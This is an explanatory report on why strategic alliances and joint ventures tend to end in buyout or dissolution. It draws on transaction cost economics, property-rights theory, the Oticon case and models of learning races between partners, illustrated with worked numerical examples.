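# Why strategic alliances and joint ventures drift toward integration or dissolution

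## What alliances and joint ventures are, and how they end

In a strategic alliance, firms agree to pool some of their resources and decisions while remaining separately owned. A joint venture is an alliance in which the partners jointly own a separate company. Firms use both to develop technology, build factories and enter foreign markets. Curtin and Collins report in *Seven Practical Tips for Negotiating Joint Venture Deals* that firms formed 50% more sizeable joint ventures in 2024 than in 2022, a period when mergers and acquisitions declined.

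Many of these arrangements end with one owner or none. In August 2026, the media company Hearst paid Disney $1.2 billion in cash for its half of A&E Global Media, a television group the two had owned equally since 2012. Hearst's chief executive, Steven Swartz, said the partners thought one of them should probably buy out the other so that A&E could experiment more and perhaps move faster (Fischer, 2026, *Hearst bought A&E to avoid selling at a low price, CEO says*). A month later, the Indian company LT Foods was buying its Japanese partner Kameda Seika's remaining 49% of their rice-snacks joint venture (Mishra, 2026, *India's LT Foods buys out Kameda Seika from JV*).

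Ford and the Korean battery maker SK On set up the joint venture BlueOval SK in 2021 to build three battery plants, with a planned investment of $11.4 billion. In December 2025 they agreed to dissolve it. According to Supply Chain Dive, the terms give a Ford subsidiary the two plants in Kentucky and SK On the one in Tennessee.

### Market, hierarchy and hybrid

Economists sort the ways of organizing an activity by who owns the assets, who decides and who keeps the profit. Ménard (2021), in *Hybrids*, does this with two imaginary firms. Each has a core business and an additional asset, and the additional assets earn nothing unless the firms use them together.

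Suppose the firms are a carmaker and a battery maker. The carmaker has assembly plants and a brand, as well as an empty site next to one of the plants. The battery maker has its own factories and a team of engineers who know how to start up a new one. The firms can create a battery plant by combining the site with the team.

| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | Each firm owns its own | Each firm owns its core business; the two pool the site and the team | One owner holds everything |
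| Who decides | Each firm for itself | Each firm for its core business; both together for the battery plant | One board |
| Who keeps the profit | Each firm keeps its own | Each firm keeps its core profit; the two divide the plant's profit | The one owner |

In a market, the firms trade with each other. The carmaker leases out its site or buys cells at a price, and either firm can look elsewhere when the deal stops suiting it. In a hierarchy, the work is organized inside one firm, where a manager can settle a dispute by order. The carmaker would create a hierarchy by buying the battery maker. A hybrid falls between the two, with separate owners sharing some control. Its most important property for this subject is that the partners have to agree on how to adapt to change. According to Ménard, they cannot adapt unilaterally, as traders in a market can, and nobody can adapt for them by command,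 as a boss in a firm can.

Alliances are only one kind of hybrid. *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2004) surveys others, including franchise chains, farm cooperatives and long-running subcontracting. This report focuses on alliances, which can be looser or tighter.

The loosest kind of partnership is the contractual alliance, which involves no shares. Airlines use one to coordinate their schedules, maintenance, reservations and frequent-flyer programs. In a tighter kind, one partner buys a minority stake in the other, which gives it a share of the other's profit but often little say in how it is run. The National Football League, for example, took a 10% stake in the sports broadcaster ESPN. In a joint venture, the carmaker and the battery maker would set up a third company, give it the site and the team, and hold its shares.

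Accounting rules separate ownership from control more strictly than everyday speech does. Under the international accounting standards issued by the IFRS Foundation, partners have joint control only if the important decisions need the unanimous consent of the parties who share control. A partner with 49% of the shares may therefore have a full veto or none, depending on the contract. PKF's *IFRS 11 Joint Arrangements Summary* reproduces the same standard's wording, which gives the partners in a joint venture rights to its net assets, meaning whatever is left after its debts. Neither partner individually owns any of the venture's machines, which is one reason separating takes negotiation.

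### Incomplete contracts, specific assets and opportunism

According to Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, the carmaker and the battery maker can't write down at the start what each must do in every case. People intend to act rationally but have limited foresight, so every complex contract is incomplete, meaning it leaves out situations that later arise. Our two firms might agree on volumes and prices for ten years and still have no clause for a new battery chemistry or the repeal of a subsidy. Ménard adds that firms also leave gaps on purpose because they want room to adjust.

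Most gaps in a joint venture agreement do no harm, but some cause problems that emerge slowly. Honeywell, the American controls manufacturer, shared a joint venture with the Japanese firm Yamatake, and as markets became global, Honeywell began competing with the venture for customers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Designing More Durable JV Agreements* (2020), the partners then argued for years over a solution they should have negotiated at the outset. Yamatake bought Honeywell out in 2002.

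Firms often delay leaving an alliance because their investments are worth much less anywhere else. Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. Suppose the battery plant costs $1 billion, its machines make cells in the shape that one car model needs, and any other user would pay $400 million for it. Then $600 million depends on the two firms continuing to deal with each other. Besides machinery, Williamson counts location, brands and human skill. Skill can become specific gradually, as the engineers learn the carmaker's habits. The carmaker could choose among many battery makers before signing, but some years later it has only one, and the battery maker is in much the same position.

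That mutual dependence lets each side exploit the other. Opportunism is the strategic pursuit of one's own interest at the expense of the agreed cooperation. The battery maker might report a rise in costs that the carmaker can neither check nor escape. In Williamson's account, most people keep their promises most of the time, and the danger arises when an exceptional disturbance (an unforeseen change that requires the parties to adjust the terms) occurs and the stakes are high enough to make defection worthwhile.

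Opportunism is difficult to distinguish from ordinary hard bargaining. *Joint Venture Exits* (2022), a guide by the consulting firm Ankura, describes an equally owned media venture in India. The foreign partner had promised to offer certain services in the country only through the venture. The business needed money, but the local partner could not invest, would not borrow and did not approve the investments that others proposed. It also turned down what Ankura considers a fair offer for its half. The foreign partner eventually paid 40% above fair market value to free itself. Ankura guesses that the local partner knew how much the exclusivity promise was worth and held out for a share of that value. The local partner may also have valued the business more highly than the appraisers did.

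### Why firms share control anyway

Given all this, a supply contract, a license or an outright purchase might look safer. Each has its own trouble.

A supply contract leaves the carmaker exposed to the cost claims just described. A joint venture reduces that exposure because both firms invest in the plant and both lose their money if it fails. In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, the management scholar Bruce Kogut compares this to nuclear deterrence, with each side's investment as the hostage.

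A license works well for transferring a patent, but it is a poor way to transfer know-how that is embedded in the routines of a whole organization. Kogut's example is the venture in which Honeywell and the Swedish firm Ericsson developed an office telephone switch for the American market. Ericsson had the switch technology, and Honeywell knew which software features American users wanted. Neither company could probably have conveyed what it knew in a manual.

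Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, distinguishes two situations in which full ownership is the wrong answer. In a "scale" venture, the asset is too big for one firm. For example, the smallest efficient battery plant makes more cells than one carmaker can use, so two firms share it. In a "link" venture, each partner contributes something, such as a technology or a distribution network, that is tied to the rest of its business and hard to sell separately. To get one team of engineers, the carmaker would have to acquire the whole battery company and manage all its other factories and customers. A merger runs into the same difficulty. Ménard's survey adds that integration is hard to reverse and weakens incentives, since the battery company's former owners no longer depend on its profits.

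Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2015) observe that producers in a number of industries have been moving away from vertical integration, because no single firm can stay at the cutting edge of every technology its products need. Firms therefore face some pressure away from single ownership as well as toward it.

Some motives for forming joint ventures have little to do with efficiency. Governments have sometimes required foreign firms to share ownership in order to invest. Kogut also points out that in industries with few competitors, a joint venture can reduce competition and raise firms' profits at their customers' expense.

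### Endings, and changes short of an ending

In integration, one partner takes full ownership and control, as Hearst did. About 65% of joint ventures end this way, by Ankura's count. In dissolution, the partners close or split up the shared activity and separate. In 2022, for example, the carmaker Stellantis and its Chinese partner GAC decided to close a loss-making venture that built Jeeps. *All Joint Ventures Come to an End* (Pyle, 2022) lists it among several break-ups that year.

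The dissolution of BlueOval SK is harder to classify. S&P Global (2026) attributes it to slowing demand for battery-electric cars and the expiry of American subsidies, so the partners could part without quarreling. SK On said that it would continue "strategic cooperation" with Ford, as Batteries International reported. Although the venture dissolved, each of its three plants passed to a single owner, so a study of ventures would record one dissolution while a study of factories would record three moves into hierarchy.

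Partners can also sell the whole business to an outsider or float it on a stock exchange, as GSK and Pfizer did when they listed Haleon, their consumer health venture, in London in 2022. Neither route counts as integration here, because no partner ends up in charge. The possibility of an outside sale still affects the other endings. Hearst considered selling A&E to a third party but concluded that it would have fetched "a really low price", so the buyout was partly due to weak demand for cable channels as well as the slowness of joint ownership.

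Expiry belongs in a different category because it determines only when the partners must choose what to do next. Some agreements run for a fixed term, and some depend on a government permit that lapses. When the date arrives, the partners may renew, one may buy the other's shares, or they may shut the business.

An alliance or joint venture can change a good deal without ending. A&E began in 1984 with Hearst, the broadcaster ABC and the Rockefeller Group's Entertainment Channel as its owners. In 1993 Rockefeller sold its stake to the other two and NBC. Disney acquired ABC's parent company in 1996, and with it the stake in A&E, and NBC's successor left in 2012. A&E had four endings in 42 years if every change of owner counts as one, but only one if an ending means the end of shared ownership. Partners may also keep the same shares and rewrite the contract. *Governance Changes in Strategic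 Alliances* found that such renegotiations were more likely after a change of strategy and where the original agreement contained weaker deterrents.

### The hazard rate

Researchers compare how quickly ventures end using the hazard rate, which is the share of ventures operating at the start of a period that end during it. Suppose 100 joint ventures start together. Ten end in the first year, so the hazard rate is 10%. Of the remaining 90, 18 end in the second year, and the rate is 20%. Another 18 of the remaining 72 end in the third year, so the rate rises to 25% even though the number of endings is the same.

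The method also works for ventures whose outcome is not yet known. When Kogut calculated hazard rates for 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States, he excluded from the third-year base those that had already ended and those too young to have reached a third year. Counting the young ventures as survivors would have made joint ventures look more durable than they are.

Researchers can also split the rate by type of ending, since the causes may differ. If 12 of the 18 third-year endings are buyouts and six are dissolutions, the hazard is about 17% for a buyout and about 8% for a dissolution. *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* applies this approach to 459 ventures in China, of which the foreign parent had acquired or divested 110, and finds that changes in risk had a stronger effect on acquisitions than on divestments.

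At a constant hazard rate of 6.7% a year, half of all ventures would end within ten years, the median lifespan that Ankura reports. The real rate may not be constant. If partners leave once they have learned each other's skills, for instance, it should start low and climb.

### The competing explanations

Learning is one of several explanations for why these ventures end. Another is that shared control is an inefficient way to run anything that needs frequent adjustment, so a single owner or an ordinary market contract eventually replaces it. Other explanations are deadlock between partners who can block each other, exits that the partners planned from the start, and changes in the market or the law that removed the reason for sharing control. More than one explanation can apply to the same venture. Which ones are right also matters for mixed human-AI regimes, a newer kind of shared control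 in which people and an AI system divide decisions and people can review or override the system. If divided control is unstable in itself, such regimes should tend toward full automation or back to full human control. There is much less reason to expect this if ventures end mainly because two owners want the same profits.

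## The view that forms between market and firm are hard to sustain

In his 1975 book *Markets and Hierarchies*, Oliver Williamson accepted that there were forms between market and hierarchy, but he thought they were less efficient in the long run than either and called them "unstable" and "transitory". The view persisted in economics for years, according to Ménard, although Williamson had given up the general claim by 1985. He seems to have kept it for joint ventures. In the foreword to *Economics of Interfirm Networks* (2005), which opens with a chapter by Williamson, Theurl attributes to him the view that alliances and joint ventures are frequently "merely transitional".

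An inefficient arrangement can survive for a long time if nothing makes the owners reconsider it. The claim that joint ventures drift toward a single owner or an ordinary contract therefore needs a mechanism, and Williamson proposed one in 1991.

### Adapting by consent

Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, distinguished market, hybrid and hierarchy partly by how well each adapts to change. Some changes need no coordination. If the price of nickel rises, the battery maker can use less nickel and the carmaker can charge more for its cars without consulting each other. Markets are good at this kind of adaptation because each firm can learn most of what it needs from the price.

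Other changes only work if everyone makes them together. If the carmaker redesigns its car around a flatter battery, the plant has to retool and have the new cells ready when the new car is. The plant can't learn from prices what to make or by when.

Inside a single firm, a manager could order the change, and the courts generally refuse to hear disputes between two divisions. In a joint venture, the carmaker can't retool the shared plant until the battery maker agrees, and the battery maker can ask for something in return, perhaps a higher price for its cells. Every disturbance of this kind reopens the bargain. The organizational economist Nicolai Foss writes in *“Disturbances” in Transaction Cost Economics* (2007) that more disturbances mean "more levers for opportunistic recontracting".

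Partners can write rules for reaching agreement, as in an example from Williamson's chapter in Theurl's collection. Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company signed a 32-year coal supply contract that counted a price more than 10% away from the market price as a hardship. The party that felt wronged could then submit a written claim with supporting data, and the two had 60 days to agree before the matter went to arbitration. Williamson presents this as a hybrid that works. It is easy to handle with one claim every few years, but it would work less well in a turbulent business, where claims could be more frequent. Six claims a year, each taking the full 60 days, would keep the parties negotiating for 360 days.

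### A worked example

Theurl's collection also contains Williamson's diagram of how the costs of markets, hybrids and firms change with asset specificity. When any firm could use the assets, the market costs least and the firm costs most, because a firm has to pay for its bureaucracy. As the assets become more specific, costs rise fastest in the market and slowest in the firm. The hybrid falls between the two in both its initial cost and how fast that cost rises.

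To illustrate the effect of disturbances with invented numbers, let *n* be the number of disturbances per year and *k* the specificity of the assets, with costs in millions of dollars per year.

- In the market, the cost is *nk*. Each disturbance costs more when the firms depend on each other more.
- In the hybrid, the cost is 2 + *n*(1 + *k*/2). The partners pay 2 to run their joint committees and 1 to reach agreement on each disturbance. Their safeguards halve the damage that specificity does.
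- In the firm, the cost is 12. This pays for supervisors and for the weaker motivation of salaried staff, and the manager settles each disturbance at no extra cost.

| Specificity | Market, *n* = 2 | Hybrid, *n* = 2 | Firm, *n* = 2 | Market, *n* = 6 | Hybrid, *n* = 6 | Firm, *n* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| *k* = 6 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 36 | 26 | 12 |
| *k* = 10 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 60 | 38 | 12 |

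With two disturbances a year, the market costs 2*k* and the hybrid costs 4 + *k*, so the hybrid is cheaper than the market when *k* is above 4. It is cheaper than the firm when *k* is below 8. The partners therefore do best to share control when *k* is between 4 and 8.

With six disturbances, the hybrid costs 8 + 3*k*. It is now cheaper than the market only if *k* is above about 2.7, and cheaper than the firm only if *k* is below about 1.3. No value of *k* satisfies both conditions, so the hybrid is never the cheapest. It comes closest at *k* = 2, where it costs 2 more than either alternative. The range of *k* in which the hybrid is cheapest disappears at four disturbances a year.

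A joint venture with a specificity of 6 would therefore be integrated into a firm if disturbances rose from two a year to six. With these numbers, every hybrid displaced by more frequent disturbances ends in integration. A hybrid becomes a market contract if its specificity falls. If the battery plant switches to standard cells that any carmaker could use, and *k* drops from 6 to 2 while *n* stays at 2, the partners would do better to separate and trade at arm's length. According to Foss, Williamson made the broader prediction that frequent disturbances would push hybrids toward both markets and hierarchies.

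The example favors the firm by assuming that its cost stays at 12 however many disturbances occur. Suppose instead that the firm pays 6 plus 3 for each disturbance. Its cost is still 12 when *n* is 2, but 24 when *n* is 6, and the hybrid then remains the cheapest for *k* between about 2.7 and 5.3. So the argument depends on orders adding little to a firm's costs even when it has to issue many of them, which people who have worked in large companies may doubt.

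Foss questions a different part of the argument, the claim that frequency matters. If the partners can anticipate a disturbance, they can provide for it in the contract. Nickel prices may change every day, but a formula in the contract can adjust the price of cells each time without a meeting. A subsidy may be repealed only once, but if nobody planned for it, the partners have to renegotiate everything. On this view, *n* should count only the surprises. If the partners foresee four of the six disturbances and write rules for them, *n* falls back to 2 and the hybrid is viable again. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson emphasized "outlier disturbances", which is closer to Foss's version.

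Foss wrote in 2007 that virtually nobody had studied how disturbances affect the stability of hybrids. He welcomed Yadong Luo's study of 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging market. Luo expected partners to behave more opportunistically where the industry was unstable, where information was hard to verify and where the law was hard to enforce. The reported results support the expectations about information and law. They fit Foss's objection reasonably well, since a partner who can neither check a claim nor sue over it is exposed even in a stable industry. But Luo measured opportunism and performance, and a venture can continue despite a good deal of opportunism.

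### Incentives that belong together

Williamson's mechanism concerns what happens after a surprise. A second argument is that some mixed arrangements motivate people badly even when nothing unexpected happens.

In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) studied three ways to motivate a worker: strong performance pay, ownership of the assets and freedom from direct control. They argued that the three are complementary, meaning each is more useful when the others are present. We should then usually find them together or not at all, and they compared this prediction with evidence on how companies organize and pay their sales forces.

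The reasoning starts from the fact that some work is hard to measure. Suppose the carmaker pays the battery maker for each cell it produces. If the battery maker owns the machines, it has a reason to maintain them because it bears the cost when they wear out. If the carmaker owns them, the same payment encourages the battery maker to run them hard and skip maintenance, which is difficult to observe. In that case the carmaker would do better to pay a flat fee and send a supervisor.

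Suppose the independent contractor, with strong performance pay and its own machines, produces a value of 10, and the supervised operator, with a flat fee and somebody else's machines, produces 9. Strong performance pay with somebody else's machines might produce 5, and a flat fee with one's own machines 6. A manager who gives the supervised operator strong performance pay, thinking that some market discipline must be better than none, would reduce the value from 9 to 5.

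In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) described an early recommendation of his that a company charge its factories for borrowing, at a price determined partly through a market-like process. He now considers such attempts to bring the market inside the firm generally misguided. *Crafting Internal Hybrids* (Zenger, 2002) describes autonomous work teams, group rewards and similar programs as attempts to add market elements to a hierarchy. According to Foss, Zenger's complaint is that managers often change the structure without changing pay or performance measures to match, and the result is unstable.

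This is weaker evidence against joint ventures than it may appear, because complementarity is a problem mainly for hybrids that are market-like in some respects and firm-like in others. A joint venture sits roughly halfway between market and firm on ownership, pay and control. Foss (2007), in *What Are Hybrid Forms and How Can They Be Modeled?*, names joint ventures as a case in which the three move together, and says that most other hybrids mix market-like and firm-like features.

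This view can still explain how a balanced venture ends. Suppose the partners grow tired of committee meetings and let the carmaker run the plant alone, while each keeps half the profit. The carmaker now makes all the effort for half the return, and the battery maker depends on decisions it can't influence. They could restore the old balance, but it may be simpler for the battery maker to sell its half to the carmaker. The view predicts that a venture will move toward whichever pure form, firm or market, its first lopsided change resembles. A partner that takes over management is likely to become the owner, whereas partners that start paying each other market prices for everything are likely to end up as ordinary traders.

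Mixtures don't always do badly, however. In *Both Market and Hierarchy*, Makadok and Coff (2009) changed one assumption in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model by allowing work on a hard-to-measure task to make a person more productive at an easy-to-measure one. If the battery maker's engineers learn from helping the carmaker's engineers, and so produce more cells themselves, payment per cell also rewards the helping, even though nobody measures it. Strong incentive pay can therefore make sense for people who own nothing and work under a boss's authority, a combination that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rules out.

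Makadok and Coff's model predicts no general drift toward integration or dissolution. A mixture of market and firm should last as long as cooperation makes each side better at its own measured work, and become fragile if that stops. The model describes one principal, such as an employer, and one agent, so applying it to two firms with equal shares goes beyond what it covers.

### Two vetoes over one asset

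Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argued against joint ownership even assuming that partners bargain without friction. In their model, the parties always reach an efficient agreement, but joint ownership distorts their earlier decisions about how much to invest because each party anticipates how the bargaining will go.

Their example is a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. Nobody else would pay for it, and the parties can't contract for it in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split of 240 gives the chef 80, less than the lessons cost, so the chef doesn't take them. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240 evenly. The chef then gets 120, so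 the lessons are worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to the battery plant. Suppose each partner can spend $150 million training its staff, which adds $240 million to the plant's value. A sole owner can collect the full value of its own training because it can run the plant without the other firm, whereas a firm that needs the other's permission has to bargain and gets half of that value.

| Who owns the plant | Carmaker's return on its training | Battery maker's return on its training |
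|---|---|---|
| Carmaker alone | $240 million | $120 million |
| Battery maker alone | $120 million | $240 million |
| Both, each with a veto | $120 million | $120 million |

Under sole ownership, the owner trains its staff and the other firm doesn't. Under joint ownership neither does, because each would spend $150 million to get $120 million back. Handing the battery maker's shares to the carmaker would double the carmaker's return and leave the battery maker's unchanged, since the battery maker had to bargain anyway. Hart and Moore prove this more generally: in their model, no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. (If the training cost only $100 million, both firms would pay for it whoever owned the plant, so joint ownership does no harm when investments are cheap enough.)

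Here the model predicts integration and also which partner should buy out the others. If only one partner has an important investment to make, that partner should own everything. If the asset adds nothing to anyone's investment without one particular partner, that partner should own it, even if others do most of the investing.

The model does not fully explain drift, though, because Hart and Moore assume that the parties choose the best ownership structure at the start, in which case inefficient joint ventures would never form. One possible explanation is that the best structure changes as the parties make different kinds of investment. Hart and Moore's result covers investments in people's skills, and they concede in a footnote that physical investments may be different. If two parties build a machine for sale and only one of them owns it, the other gets nothing from the sale and has no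 reason to help, so joint ownership may be better. A battery plant needs both kinds of investment, but at different times. Joint ownership could suit the plant during construction but not during operation, when most of the improvements come from know-how.

Joint ownership is also harmless when both partners are indispensable. If neither firm can use the plant alone, each has to bargain with the other no matter who owns it. That changes once one partner learns to manage without the other, because ownership then affects what each can expect from bargaining.

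Holmstrom (1999) notes in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* that firms own almost all the productive assets they use and employees rarely own any, which is hard to explain with a model of individual owners. He suggests that a firm's ownership of the assets lets its chief executive set the rules for everyone who works with them. This is another reason to expect single ownership, since two parents with vetoes can't change the rules of their joint venture unless they agree.

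#### When the partners expect to meet again

The calculation changes if the partners invest every year and care about the future. Suppose each firm spends $150 million a year on staff training and receives half of the combined value of $480 million, for a gain of $90 million. A firm that skips the training one year still gets half the value of its partner's training, or $120 million, so it gains an extra $30 million that year. But if its partner responds by never investing again, the firm loses $90 million in every later year. It will therefore keep investing unless it discounts the future very heavily.

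The weakness of joint ownership helps restrain both firms, because a quarrel would leave them with nothing. If the carmaker were the sole owner, it could carry on alone after a quarrel and still gain $90 million a year, as much as it would get from an equal split of the gains from cooperation. The threat of a quarrel would therefore restrain it only if it had been promised more than half of those gains.

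This exception can hold if the partners expect joint ownership to last, but it fails if they know the venture will close on a certain date. Neither then has anything to lose by skipping the training in the final year. Both can foresee that, so the threat also fails in the year before, and so on back to the present. A rumor of a buyout may be enough to stop the investment that made the venture worth keeping.

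### Promises not to interfere

These arguments make a buyout look attractive. The carmaker could buy the battery maker, leave its engineers alone while things go well, and step in only when the two businesses need to change together. This would seem to combine the motivation of an independent firm with the coordination of a single one.

Williamson called this selective intervention and argued that it was impossible. An owner who can intervene when it is useful can also intervene when it is merely convenient, and no court will enforce a promise to a subordinate division. In his chapter for Theurl's collection, Williamson calls any such promise of autonomy "a delusion". The engineers know that the promise does not bind the owner, so they put in less effort than the owners of an independent business would.

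*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) tested the idea on Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker. Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988, cut costs and then abolished the departments. In August 1991 the headquarters staff moved into a new building where nobody had a fixed desk. Employees could propose projects and choose which ones to join, and project leaders competed for staff and negotiated their pay. Kolind called it the "spaghetti organization", and its admirers described it as a free market inside a company.

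Oticon halved its product development time, and its profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994. But a committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve every project, and it could still intervene after approval. It often halted projects or moved people off them, sometimes because the technology had changed and sometimes because it decided that an idea had been bad from the start. Employees grew frustrated, and at a staff meeting the company held in 1995 under the title "Take shots at top management!", they complained that managers interrupted projects for no apparent reason and that Oticon was better at starting projects than at finishing them.

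From 1996 Oticon restored much of the hierarchy. Managers took back most of the initiative in starting projects, appointed the project leaders and limited those leaders' say over pay. They also adopted a policy of seeing approved projects through, and according to Foss they largely kept to it. Foss argues that employees could trust a promise of non-interference more after the company had become more hierarchical because managers now examined ideas carefully before approving them, so they had fewer reasons to change their minds. He adds that in a hierarchy with more layers, top managers know less about each project and would have to overrule more people to interfere with it.

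Foss also considers other causes. Employees joined more projects than they had time for, and project leaders poached one another's staff. About 70 projects were running at any time, but the committee kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Foss gives more weight to the interference because he thinks better project management could have solved these problems without a reorganization. The 2003 version of *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* says only that managerial meddling "arguably caused" the change. Foss relied mainly on earlier written accounts, along with interviews with Kolind and a personnel manager, so the evidence does not rule out the other explanations.

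*Untangling spaghetti* (2014), a case study from the business school IMD, instead reports that Oticon's bottom-up organization increased sales for almost two decades but gradually became too fragmented and costly as the company grew. It says the redesign followed an expensive product failure and the arrival of a new president. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same retreat, since Foss says that Oticon kept a good deal of delegation after 1996. But if IMD's timeline is right, the mixture of market and firm was much more durable than Foss's argument suggests.

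In theory, a manager who expects to work with the same people for years may resist overruling them, because losing their trust would do more harm than one bad project. In the comments under Foss's post on hybrid forms, Makadok went further and argued that a boss has no motive to interfere if the employee's goals are well aligned with the job. Foss replied that an approved project may later turn out to be a mistake, but conceded the point when Makadok answered that a well-aligned employee would then want to stop it too. But this assumes that the boss and employee agree on which projects are failing, and at Oticon they often didn't. Coff, Makadok's co-author, thought owners could credibly hand over authority in small doses, but that radical experiments usually depended on a charismatic leader and didn't last.

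Oticon moved toward hierarchy because its managers had always held the final say. Foss describes decision rights inside a firm as loaned, whereas a partner in a joint venture owns its share of control and can enforce it in court. He therefore expects alliances between firms to perform better than imitation markets inside firms, except where assets are extremely specific. This gives the carmaker a reason to hesitate before a buyout. Afterward, it could order the plant retooled, but it could no longer convince the battery maker's engineers that it would leave them alone.

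## The view that partners learn what they need and then leave

Partners who are indispensable to each other at the start may not stay that way, because each can learn how the other does things by working beside it. After five years in the battery plant, the carmaker's staff may be able to start up the next one by themselves.

Hamel (1991) studied nine international alliances in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* and concluded that partners may compete for each other's skills while they cooperate. He distinguished between gaining access to a skill and internalizing it. For example, in a joint venture between a carmaker and a battery maker, the carmaker has access to the battery maker's know-how through the cells the plant produces while the venture runs. Once the carmaker's own people can make the cells, it has internalized the know-how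 and keeps it after the venture ends.

Some partners are much better at learning from the other than others are. In Hamel's account, a firm learns more if it sets out to learn and its staff are willing to be taught, and the firms' daily dealings may matter more than the legal form of the alliance. *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) quotes one of Hamel's interviewees, an executive at an American industrial products company, on its 20-year alliance with a Japanese firm: "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology". The Japanese firm had gone on to compete with the American one outside Japan.

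Hamel also warned that an alliance's length may be a poor measure of its success. One partner may learn everything it wanted from an alliance that ends after four years, or slowly train a competitor in one that lasts 20.

In *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, Inkpen and Beamish (1997) developed a theory of why these ventures break up early. For example, a foreign firm may bring a technology while its local partner knows the customers, the officials and the labor market. Each needs what the other has, which gives both some bargaining power. Once the foreign firm has learned to handle the local market, it can do without its partner, and the original bargain is obsolete. Inkpen and Beamish call a venture unstable when the partners' relationship undergoes a major change that at least one of them considers unplanned and premature, which excludes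 breakups that both partners planned.

The theory is clearer about which partner gains the advantage than about how the venture ends. A foreign firm that has learned enough might buy the local partner's shares, which would be integration, or it might leave and open its own local business, which would probably mean dissolution. Learning also does not free a partner from what Hennart called a scale venture, since the plant is still too big for one carmaker even after the carmaker has learned to run it.

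### Why learning can become a race

Only some of what a firm learns gives it a reason to leave. *The Scope of Alliances* defines private benefits as those that go to only some of the partners, and common benefits as those that go to all partners collectively. If the battery plant's engineers find a cheaper way to dry the coating on a cell, the cheaper cells from the joint plant are a common benefit. If the carmaker also uses the method in its own motorcycle-battery factory, the savings there are a private benefit.

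*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) argues that the two kinds of benefit create different incentives to invest in learning. A firm can start collecting private benefits as soon as it has learned enough, whether or not its partner has learned anything. If the carmaker finishes first and has little else to gain from the venture, it has no reason to go on teaching the battery maker, which is left with only part of what it wanted to learn. Both firms can foresee this, so they enter a learning race, in which each tries to finish first. Each might send its best engineers to the plant with instructions to ask a lot of questions and answer few.

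Common benefits have the opposite effect when they depend on both firms learning their parts. The carmaker then gains nothing by finishing first and does better to help the battery maker catch up. Khanna and colleagues therefore expect competition between partners to be most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones.

That ratio depends on what else the firm does. Khanna and colleagues propose a measure called relative scope, which compares the range of markets the alliance covers with the range the firm serves. A company that makes only car batteries has few other places to use what it learns, while a conglomerate that also makes power tools, buses and home storage systems has many. The same venture can be one partner's whole business and, for the other, a way to learn skills to use elsewhere. Kapmeier (2005), in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*,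 likens private benefits to a hidden agenda, a comparison that fits the conglomerate's position fairly well.

*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that the framework relies on simple economic models and is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. Another problem is that a firm likely to lose the learning race has no obvious reason to enter it. It might enter because it misjudges its partner, or because it gets something else in return, such as access to a market.

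### When a partner leaves, and when it only asks for more

Suppose the carmaker earns $6 million a year in the venture. On its own, it would earn $4 million a year before learning to make cells and $9 million afterward. It will stay until it has learned, then leave and earn $3 million more a year. If learning would raise its income outside the venture to only $5 million, it will stay even after it has learned.

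This comparison leaves out the battery maker, which could offer the carmaker more money to stay. Say the battery maker also earns $6 million inside the venture and would earn $4 million alone. Together the firms make $12 million, $4 million more than they would apart, and they split that gain equally.

If the carmaker learns enough to earn $5 million alone, the gain from staying together falls to $3 million. If the firms split that gain equally, the carmaker earns $6.5 million in total and the battery maker earns $5.5 million. If the carmaker could earn $7 million alone, that would be more than it used to earn in the venture. But the venture can still survive, because the battery maker would rather accept $4.5 million than go back to $4 million. The firms make more apart than together only when the carmaker could earn more than $8 million alone, and then no division of the $12 million satisfies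 both.

So a partner's learning can change a venture's terms substantially without ending it. Inkpen and Beamish argue both that learning changes bargaining power and that this change breaks up the partnership, but the second effect requires a much larger gain from learning than the first.

### Why the other partner holds back

The battery maker can foresee all this when it decides how much to teach. Suppose the carmaker needs two years to learn, and the battery maker looks ten years ahead. The battery maker could prevent this by keeping its engineers away from the carmaker's staff, but the plant would run worse and make only $10 million a year, or $5 million for each firm.

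| What happens | Carmaker's yearly income after year 2 | Battery maker's yearly income after year 2 | Battery maker's ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery maker teaches; carmaker could earn $5 million alone | $6.5 million | $5.5 million | $56 million |
| Battery maker teaches; carmaker could earn $7 million alone | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | $48 million |
| Battery maker teaches; carmaker could earn $9 million alone, so it leaves | $9 million | $4 million | $44 million |
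| Battery maker withholds its knowledge | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million |

The battery maker should teach the carmaker if the carmaker could then earn only $5 million alone, and hold back if the carmaker could earn $7 million or $9 million. At $7 million, the carmaker would stay in the venture, but the battery maker would expect a worse bargain. It therefore withholds its knowledge, which costs the venture $2 million a year.

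Holding back also makes the venture more fragile. Each firm now earns only $1 million a year more by staying than by leaving, down from $2 million, so a fall in demand that the venture would once have survived could now end it. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes this trap, arguing that being a good partner invites exploitation, but that partners who try to exploit each other reduce what they can learn together.

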